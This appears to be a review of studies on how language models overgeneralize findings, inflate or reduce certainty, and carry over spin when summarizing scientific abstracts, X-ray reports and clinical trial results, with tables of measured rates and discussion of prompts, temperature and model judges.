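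Newer models still tended to overgeneralize more when all models were compared on the medical abstracts, but the trend was weaker. With the simple prompt, net overgeneralization rose from 31% with LLaMA 2 to 69% with LLaMA 3.3, and from −1% to 11% to 20% across the three Claude models. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 14% to 30% to 45%, then fell to 21% with ChatGPT-4.5. DeepSeek scored 26%, lower than both GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. The average was 18.5% for the older models and 32% for the newer ones, though the newer models' average drops to about 25% without LLaMA 3.3. Hidden settings may explain some of the difference, because the researchers used most of the newer models through public chat sites and the older ones in this comparison through programming interfaces.

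Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training for helpfulness may cause models to overgeneralize. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident and widely applicable ones, the model may learn to leave out the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this explanation.

### Asking for accuracy

Compared with the simple prompt, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek had the biggest increase, from 46 generalized summaries to 87. Of the six models tested with both prompts, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24.

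Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that this resembles a finding in psychology that people told not to think of something tend to think of it more. Length is another possible cause. A summary counts as overgeneralized if it contains even one generalized conclusion, so a longer summary has more chances to count, and the regressions did not adjust for length. If the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries, the score could have risen even if each sentence was as careful as before.

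The study also tried only one wording of the request. Max Rollwage, a vice president at the mental health company Limbic, says in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results. The safest reading is that a general request for accuracy is not enough. The results don't show whether a specific instruction to keep the patient group, the dose and the follow-up time would work.

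Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, had a larger effect. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half of the summaries at 0.7 were generalized, about 19% of those at 0 would be. Research on rewritten findings has produced a conflicting result, however. Most people can't lower the temperature, because public chat sites rarely let users set it.

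### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*. Experts write its short summaries of medical research for other experts.

The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a generalized conclusion. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Live Science reported this as "five times more likely", which again confuses odds with probability. If a third of the experts' summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 71% of the models' summaries did, a little more than twice the experts' rate.

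The combined figure covers models with very different results. The odds ratios compared with the experts were 2.1 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek, all converted from the paper's regression coefficients. Three runs of ChatGPT-4 on the same articles gave 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5, so a single run gives only a rough estimate.

*NEJM Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate, and the models might have done better in a comparison with their summaries.

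### Is a change of tense an error?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts that the summaries differ from the abstracts but questions whether the differences are mistakes. He argues that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. Scientists routinely go further in the discussion section, where they have to explain what a result might mean. Readers expect a summary to explain some of this too, and the study has no way to separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

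Peters and Chin-Yee judged each summary against its source, not by whether a broader claim was true or justified. They reasoned that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims that the text makes. They also accept that generics can be justified and useful, for example to readers who want to know what a result means for them now.

This is a good defence of the study as a measure of faithfulness, but it also rules out some stronger descriptions of the result. Utrecht University announced that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study did not test whether the conclusions were true, and some of the broader ones may well be.

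Grawitch's objection is strongest on tense. For the older models, the paper breaks down the overgeneralized summaries by type of shift. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a summary that adds one to a past-tense source makes both shifts. For these models, then, the main score in effect counts summaries that put a past-tense source into the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense for results, which may be why so few of the medical abstracts were generalized. Part of what they measured could be just a failure to follow that house style.

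But some of the changes remove information that a doctor might need. One medical abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It added that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group, omitting the doses, the time limit, the comparison with a placebo and the null result. The score counts this summary the same as one that says coffee "does not" rather than "did not" significantly increase early heartbeats, though that change of tense matters much less.

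The tense-based coding can also miss lost qualifications. The researchers in the constructed heart trial write that the drug "may reduce" admissions for heart failure. This claim can already count as generalized, despite the hedge, because it is in the present tense and gives no quantity. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" would therefore probably leave the score unchanged. Replacing "adults over 65 with type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack" with "people with diabetes" in a past-tense sentence would probably not change the score either. Peters and Chin-Yee propose, among other remedies, a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. For the same reason, that instruction could improve the score without restoring what a summary had left out.

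There is also some evidence that abstracts are not unusually cautious. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly 14,149 articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The articles came from eight journals, all published by MDPI. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. A summary that claims more than the abstract would then be even further from the most careful statement in the paper. However, Thelwall used only one model's ratings and did not check them against human ones, because he wanted to know how models interpret such claims. He also measured the strength of claims rather than their scope.

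### How readers take generics

The effect of a shift to the generic form depends on how people read it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, and 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Most of the experts worked in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from those two fields, six of them generics ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), six in the past tense and six with a hedge.

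All ratings used five-point scales. Across all groups, participants judged both past-tense and hedged conclusions to apply less broadly than generics, but the average differences were small (0.36 and 0.30 points). They rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points) and hedged conclusions as slightly less credible (by 0.14).

The next table shows how each group's ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople. "Impact" is how likely the participant was to read more about the finding, share it or use it.

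| Group | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Biomedical researchers who write a generic claim may therefore expect it to be read more narrowly than the public reads it. Switching to the past tense might not fix this. Psychologists lowered their breadth ratings for past-tense claims by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by 0.24 more. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense may protect lay readers less than people often assume. That weakens the case for treating every change of tense as a serious error, at least in summaries for the public.

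The models rated generics as broader and more credible than any human group did. When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the people who chose a wording preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred a plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its runs. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants, choosing "this study suggests" 56% of the time and the generic 4% of the time.

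These preferences may help explain why models write generics in summaries, but Peters and colleagues did not ask the models to summarize anything, and a model's ratings are not evidence of how it chooses words in another task. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones were in use by December 2026. The participants also read isolated sentences, so a full summary with details of the patients might leave a different impression. Models do seem to favour generics more widely. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that model-written texts were more generic than human ones by its measure.

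### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a full repeat of the 2025 experiment with models from 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. But he used a single article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and calls the test anecdotal.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) is the closest large test. It studied systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations, and it uses "smoothing" for conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. The method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for limits and contrary evidence. A model judge then compares the conclusion with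 everything found and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially overstated, and 4 or more means severely overstated.

They used questions from four benchmarks. These are the results for the largest set, ResearcherBench, with between 404 and 445 conclusions for each system.

| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
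| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The models of 2025 still produced overstated conclusions. The percentages are not comparable with those from the earlier study, because combining many documents is harder than summarizing one abstract and each system found its own sources. Some systems also cite pages they have barely used. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. This problem does not arise when a user pastes in the text to summarize.

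The systems also ranked differently in 2025, which is another reason not to rely on the advice from that year. The Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts then, but here both Claude systems overstated their conclusions about twice as often as the two GPT systems.

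## Changes in certainty when findings are rewritten

A summary can keep the scope of a finding and still change how certain it sounds, for example by turning "may reduce" into "reduces". Peters and Chin-Yee coded the scope of claims, so their score could easily miss this change.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had language models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports, then checked whether each new version sounded more or less certain than its source. They call a change in either direction certainty distortion, provided that the task was meant to preserve the meaning. They ran the experiments from March to May 2026, mainly on each developer's smaller models. Newer models were in use by December 2026, so researchers may want to look for more recent tests.

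### The certainty difference and the distortion rate

Let c be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The certainty difference for a source and its rewritten version is:

δ = c(rewritten version) − c(source)

If δ is positive, the new version sounds more certain, and if it is negative, less certain. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which the certainty changed:

CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / (number of pairs)

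The sentences and certainty values in this table are invented.

| Source | Rewritten version | c before | c after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce admissions. | The drug reduces admissions. | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| The results suggest that the beetles steer by starlight. | The results show that the beetles steer by starlight. | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Late frosts could explain the poor harvest. | Late frosts probably explain the poor harvest. | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
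| A cracked weld probably caused the collapse. | The collapse was probably due to a cracked weld. | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The vaccine prevented infection in mice. | The vaccine appeared to prevent infection in mice. | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Certainty changed in four of the five pairs, so the distortion rate is 80%. It rose in three pairs and fell in one, so the ratio of increases to decreases is 3. The rate doesn't measure the size of a change, so the first pair counts no more than the second.

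### Earlier ways to score certainty

Counting hedges is the simplest way to estimate how certain a statement of a finding is, but it works only moderately well. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) asked trained annotators to rate the certainty of findings from abstracts and news articles, and the number of hedges correlated with their ratings at 0.55. One sentence in the data, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", contains no hedge from the paper's list but expresses a lot of doubt. Pei and Jurgens also trained a small language model to predict the ratings and applied it to 6,586 findings and their news versions. On average, the news versions were less certain than the abstracts.

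Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers rate the certainty of scientific findings on a four-level scale, both as stated in the paper and as reported in a news article or tweet. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* reports that the level changed for 60% of the findings, and that certainty rose in 33% of the pairs of paper and news findings. The crowdworkers rated each sentence separately and agreed only moderately, so some of these changes are probably noise.

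Belem and colleagues tested estimators of both kinds on sentences whose certainty they had raised or lowered. The estimators detected decreases but mostly missed increases, because they already gave ordinary scientific sentences very high scores. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" in one sentence raised the score only from 0.997 to 0.999.

### The blind pairwise judge

To avoid this problem, Belem and colleagues had a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. They labeled the texts A and B without indicating which was the source. The judge first explained what made each text sound certain or uncertain, then chose one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.

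Model judges sometimes favour a text because of its position, so the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If both runs favour the same text but by different amounts, the weaker verdict counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie. The two runs contradicted each other in this way in 7% to 18% of the science pairs. A stronger model judged half of these pairs to be ties and could not decide on another third.

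An earlier version of the judge, with three possible answers, detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. People found these pairs hard to judge too, and the final judge uses a finer scale, so 13% is only a rough guide to the final judge's false alarm rate. But a distortion rate near 13% may mean that certainty has changed little.

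### How much human agreement is enough?

For the human check, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 US adults with university degrees and kept 129 after quality checks. Each person compared the two texts in 20 pairs, drawn from a set of 240. Each pair contained a scientific finding and a model's paraphrase or news version of it. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

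The judge's verdicts had a moderate rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict. The average participant's verdicts correlated with those of the other participants at 0.34, so the judge predicted the group's view better than a typical participant did.

With agreement as low as 0.25, one person's verdict on one sentence is weak evidence, because the next reader may well disagree. But an average over many readers is more stable. Each pair had about 11 raters (129 × 20 / 240). If we treat 0.25 as the reliability of a single rater, the standard formula for pooled ratings gives:

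Reliability of the average = (11 × 0.25) / (1 + 10 × 0.25) = 0.79

The average rating is therefore a reasonable standard for testing the judge, even though individual ratings are noisy. The results are better evidence of which tasks and models change certainty more often, and in which direction, than of the exact share of sentences a given reader would find distorted. The human check included no X-ray reports, so the medical results depend on a judge that people checked only on scientific text.

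### Results by task and model

The science test used 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED, a collection that matches findings from papers with news reports and tweets. The models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist might. The medical test used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, about half of them selected for their uncertainty. The models paraphrased these or simplified them for a patient.

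The table gives the distortion rate for each task, in percent.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

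Every model changed certainty more often in news sentences than in paraphrases of the same findings. One paper reported that its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase in its news version, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered".

Most of the changes were slight. The rates for news were between 44.3% and 75.3% for changes of any size, but between 4.3% and 15.6% when only the "clearly" verdicts count. Four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases. The study's headline figure of "up to 75%" is the highest rate with slight changes included.

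### Increases and decreases

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The next table gives the ratio of increases to decreases, averaged over the two tasks in each field.

| Model | Science | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

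The two exceptions are GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, which raised certainty about as often as they lowered it on science. Llama also lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the X-ray sentences.

An imbalance between increases and decreases in certainty could arise without any bias in the model. A heavily hedged sentence has little room to become less certain, and the reverse is true of a flat assertion. If a collection contained mostly hedged sentences, even random changes would tend to increase certainty. To control for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by certainty and compared the lowest quarter with the highest.

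In the science findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sources. The models lowered it in 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. In the X-ray reports, the models raised certainty in 25% to 30% of the least certain sources, and all except Llama lowered it in less than 16% of the most certain ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also raised certainty in about 20% of the science findings that were already among the most certain. In one of these, "We show" became "Our findings demonstrate".

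Equal group sizes do not make the control complete, because the hedged and firm sentences may not have equal room to change in certainty. The ranking gives each sentence a strength score, which in the published X-ray examples falls from 8.0 at the top to about 1 in the middle and 0.00015 at the bottom. The hedged sentences therefore seem to be proportionally much further from the middle than the firm ones. This could explain part of the imbalance, but not why certainty rose in sentences that were already firm.

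### Comparison with human journalists

The same judge compared the 397 findings with news sentences people wrote about them and found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the pairs. The models' rates for news were about two to three times as high.

Belem and colleagues present this only as a rough check. The journalists may have had more context and other aims, while each model had a single sentence and a short instruction. The selection of findings probably also favoured the humans, because the test used only findings whose news version had scored at least 4 out of 5 for matching the paper's content. That would exclude many news sentences that had substantially altered the finding. Wührl and colleagues drew their pairs from the same collection and found changes in 60%, so the human rate also depends heavily on the measure. A fair comparison would give journalists and models the same sentences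 and instructions.

### Five rounds of paraphrase

People sometimes summarize summaries, so errors could build up. To test this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for up to five rounds and compared every version with the original.

On science, most of the change came in the first round of rewriting, and the rates then levelled off. In the X-ray reports, the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original kept rising, from 20% after one round to 40% after five for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed, and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

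In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (collections of fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", which turned a possible finding into a definite one. The X-ray sources had 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the science sources, so there were more hedges to lose. This may explain the difference between the two fields, but they also differ in many other ways.

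### Larger models

The main results come mostly from small models, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger or newer ones from three developers on two of the tasks. The table shows increases and decreases separately, in percent. The decreases were calculated by subtracting the increases from the total.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: less certain |
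|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger models still changed the certainty of findings, but the direction varied more than the paper's title suggests. In news sentences, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. The larger Claude models raised certainty less often than Haiku and lowered it about as often. Adding doubt to a firm result also misreports it, so a test for missing hedges alone would miss most of GPT-5.4's changes in the news task.

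GPT-5.4 mini's results need some caution because it was also the judge and might have scored its own writing too favourably. A retrained version of an older estimator by Wührl and colleagues also ranked it below GPT-5.4 nano for distortion.

### Whole abstracts and X-ray reports

The test closest to ordinary summarizing used 500 academic abstracts, chosen from 2020 so that all would be human-written. The models paraphrased each abstract and summarized its main finding in one sentence. For this test, the judge first listed the claims shared by the abstract and the model's version, then compared how certain each claim was in the two texts.

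| Model | Claims with changed certainty (%) | Claims with increased certainty (%) | Increases per decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8 | 12.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.8 | 22.7 | 10.8 |

Between 15% and 25% of the shared claims changed in certainty, and most of these became more certain. If 20% of claims change and the changes are independent, a summary with five claims has a 67% chance of containing at least one changed claim (1 − 0.8⁵). The rates were 2% to 5% for 800 full sets of X-ray findings that the models paraphrased or simplified.

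These figures are weaker evidence than the sentence results. They combine paraphrases and summaries, so they do not give a separate rate for summaries. No human study has validated this version of the judge, and Belem and colleagues call the results initial evidence. The rates also exclude omissions, because when a summary drops a cautious claim or a null result, there is no shared claim to compare.

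### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general request for accuracy made overgeneralization more common. Belem and colleagues tried more specific instructions on the two science tasks. They first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate (include unsupported content), and finally added "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text".

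With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions left the ratio of increases in certainty to decreases largely unchanged, while the third brought it close to 1 or below. In the paraphrases, increases fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while decreases fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

The prompt therefore corrected much of the average bias but did not make individual sentences reliable. Someone who reads hundreds of such summaries would no longer get an overconfident picture overall, because errors in opposite directions would offset each other, but this does not help someone who reads a single summary of one trial. Some of the remaining 40% may be false alarms by the judge, though probably not most.

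The instruction is still worth using because it takes no extra work and lowered the rate in both tasks. Belem and colleagues suggest other steps they did not test, such as showing the model examples of careful rewriting, or generating several versions and rejecting any that a checker flags.

### Possible causes

Shorter outputs were more likely to raise certainty, perhaps because hedges take up space, but length explains only part of the effect. Among news sentences within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of cases.

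Belem and colleagues asked the models how far they supported each scientific claim and found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between that support and the change in certainty. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that models strengthen claims they already accept and weaken those they doubt.

Two other explanations remain possible. Models may have learned the habits of a genre, such as the confident tone of science news, and apply them regardless of the source. That would fit the high rates for news, but it doesn't easily explain the changes in plain paraphrases. Training on human preferences may also reward decisive answers, but the study did not test this.

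The lower rates for X-ray reports have no established explanation either. When a model summarizes a general scientific claim, it may fall back on familiar, firmer wording from similar claims in its training data, but that data contains nothing about the lungs of the particular patient in an X-ray report.

### The conflict over temperature

Belem and colleagues ran their main experiments at a temperature of 1 and excluded the least probable words. On the science tasks, they also tested temperature 0, the least random setting, at which a model always chooses the most probable next word or word fragment (greedy decoding). Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty.

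Peters and Chin-Yee, by contrast, found that overgeneralization was less common at temperature 0 than at 0.7. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which studied repeated rewriting by models with seven to nine billion parameters, also found less distortion of information at lower temperatures.

The results can all be correct, because the studies measured different things:

| | Overgeneralization | Certainty distortion |
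|---|---|---|
| Source | Whole abstracts | Single sentences |
| Task | Summary | Paraphrase or news sentence |
| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| What counts | A generic, a present-tense result or a recommendation | A change in how certain the claim sounds |
| Who decides | Human coders | A model judge |

The two scores can move in opposite directions for the same sentence. Suppose a paper states that a drug "reduced admissions among the 600 men in the trial" and a summary states that it "may reduce admissions". The summary is broader and in the present tense, so it counts as an overgeneralization. But it also adds a hedge, so the certainty judge would probably record a decrease in certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the overgeneralized claims in their study often contained words such as "suggests" and "may".

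Greedy decoding might therefore keep a summary closer to the source's scope while favouring common, confident verbs. This is a guess, because neither study scored the same outputs for both scope and certainty. The models and the higher temperatures used for comparison also differed between the studies. Until someone measures both scope and certainty on the same summaries, a low temperature is not a safe general fix for lost qualifications.

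### Diagnostic uncertainty in clinical notes

The difference between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can decide whether a patient gets another scan or immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models keep such distinctions. The 1,200 documents in their benchmark are full pathology reports and sections of discharge summaries and radiology reports.

A rule-based program searched the documents for phrases that express certainty or doubt and linked each phrase to a medical condition or finding. This produced 9,184 pairs at five levels of certainty.

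| Level | Typical wording | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "evaluate for", "?" | 706 |

GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote two versions of each document at temperature 0: a short summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. For each pair, the scoring records whether the output still mentions the condition and, if so, at what level. All three models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

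Du and colleagues also compared a basic prompt with a guarded one, which told the models to use only information from the source, to keep its meaning and level of detail, and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage with the basic prompt and then with the guarded one. The last two columns include only conditions that the output still mentioned.

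| Output and model | Condition still mentioned | Same level | Stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.3 → 67.8 | 43.3 → 62.5 | 41.9 → 24.6 |
| Summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 → 62.5 | 45.6 → 62.5 | 38.1 → 23.6 |
| Summary, GPT-OSS 120B | 53.4 → 59.2 | 44.4 → 56.2 | 37.9 → 29.3 |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8 → 36.6 | 33.6 → 43.4 | 45.0 → 40.1 |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5 → 48.4 | 39.0 → 46.1 | 42.7 → 37.0 |
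| Patient version, GPT-OSS 120B | 48.1 → 50.6 | 37.8 → 47.7 | 42.8 → 34.4 |

With the basic prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty for less than half of the conditions they retained, and stated about two in five as definite. They made smaller shifts towards certainty in 4% to 6%, and shifts towards more doubt in 1% to 2%. The published categories do not account for the remaining 8% to 16%.

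The patient versions did worse than the summaries, and patients are less able to notice an error. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" in a summary can check the scan, but a patient will probably assume it is correct.

The guarded prompt helped every model on both tasks. In Claude Haiku's summaries, the share of all source pairs that appeared at the correct level rose from about 24% (0.553 × 0.433) to 42% (0.678 × 0.625). The prompt changed several things at once, so the instruction about hedges may not account for the whole gain. Even in the best case, more than a third of the retained conditions did not keep their level.

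These error rates are much higher than those for X-ray sentences in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, but the two studies count different things. In the clinical benchmark, a condition keeps its level of certainty only if the output uses wording from the same category. A patient version saying "we can't tell yet if this is pneumonia" preserves the doubt, but a program using a fixed list of phrases could miss it. Some labels are also wrong. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 pairs and found 82% of them correct. The full list of phrases also puts "possible" and "could be" under different levels.

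The five levels may also make the changes in certainty look more one-sided than they are. None of the levels covers a condition that is definitely present, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model adds doubt to a firm diagnosis. Because more than a third of the pairs are statements that something is certainly absent, the table doesn't give the rate at which the models lost hedges such as "possible".

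Failure to recognize doubt does not seem to be the main reason summaries lose it. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts with definitions of the five levels of certainty, and it chose the correct level for 78.4% of them, compared with 20% expected from guessing. It did best on "certainly absent" and worst on "possible". When ranking extracts by certainty, it got the whole order right for 86% of the sets of two but only 48% of the sets of five. A second pass that checks each diagnosis in a summary against the source, one at a time, might therefore recover some of the lost doubt, but Du and colleagues did not test this.

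## Summaries of clinical trials with null, mixed or conflicting results

A summary can keep the scope and certainty of its source and still mislead if the source contains spin, which is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data support. When a trial's primary outcome is null, for example, its authors may emphasise a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients who did better. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an estimate that about 60% of the abstracts of such trials contain spin.

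One example is a trial that compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer in 400 women. The primary outcome was time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14), so the trial did not show that treatment A was better than comparator B. The published abstract still concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" and that the results slightly favoured it. A version rewritten to remove the spin concludes that treatment A "was not more effective than comparator B".

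The hazard ratio is the same in both versions. Its interval is consistent with the cancer progressing up to 14% faster on treatment A, so the data don't establish that A is "at least as effective". But a summary that repeats the phrase would pass an entailment check because it matches the published abstract. A checker would have to compare the conclusion with the numbers to find the fault.

### Models and cancer experts rate the same abstracts

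Yun and colleagues tested whether spin affects language models more than it affects doctors and researchers. They used 30 spun abstracts from an earlier study by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, all from cancer trials with null primary outcomes. Boutron's team had written a version of each abstract without spin, within 25 words of the original's length, and replaced the treatment names with labels such as "treatment A".

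The 22 models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and OLMo, and seven models trained on medical text. All are from 2024 or earlier, so researchers may want to look for tests of newer ones. Each model read an abstract and answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10: whether the treatment would benefit patients, how rigorous the study was, how important it was, whether the full article would be interesting to read, and whether another trial would be interesting to run. Boutron's team had asked clinicians and cancer researchers the same questions.

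On average, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, while the experts rated it 0.71 points higher. Every model's increase was larger than the experts', ranging from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. The experts also rated trials as slightly less rigorous (by 0.59 points) and less important (by 0.38) when the abstract contained spin, which suggests that some of them noticed the spin and held it against the study.

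The two versions of an abstract do not contain the same facts. For instance, the rewritten breast cancer abstract adds a second null outcome and the number of deaths. Part of the gap could be a reasonable response to this extra information, but the experts read the same pairs and changed their ratings much less.

Failure to recognize spin does not explain the result either. When Yun and colleagues defined spin and asked whether each abstract contained it, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, yet it still rated the benefit 2.50 points higher for the spun abstracts when the prompt did not mention spin.

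### Spin in plain-language summaries

To test summaries as well as ratings, Yun and colleagues had all 22 models explain each abstract in words a fifth grader could understand. Three of the models then read these summaries and answered the same five questions. The table compares the three models' gaps in rated benefit for the original abstracts and for the summaries.

| Model giving the ratings | Gap for abstracts | Gap for summaries |
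|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

By this measure, simplifying the text left the spin unchanged. The gap depended much more on which model gave the ratings than on which model wrote the summary.

For one trial in children with leukaemia, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarized both an abstract with spin and a version without it. According to its summary of the spun abstract, overall survival had hardly changed, but girls had done better than boys on the treatment and using it "was a good thing for survival". According to its summary of the version without spin, the treatment "wasn't better than the regular medicine".

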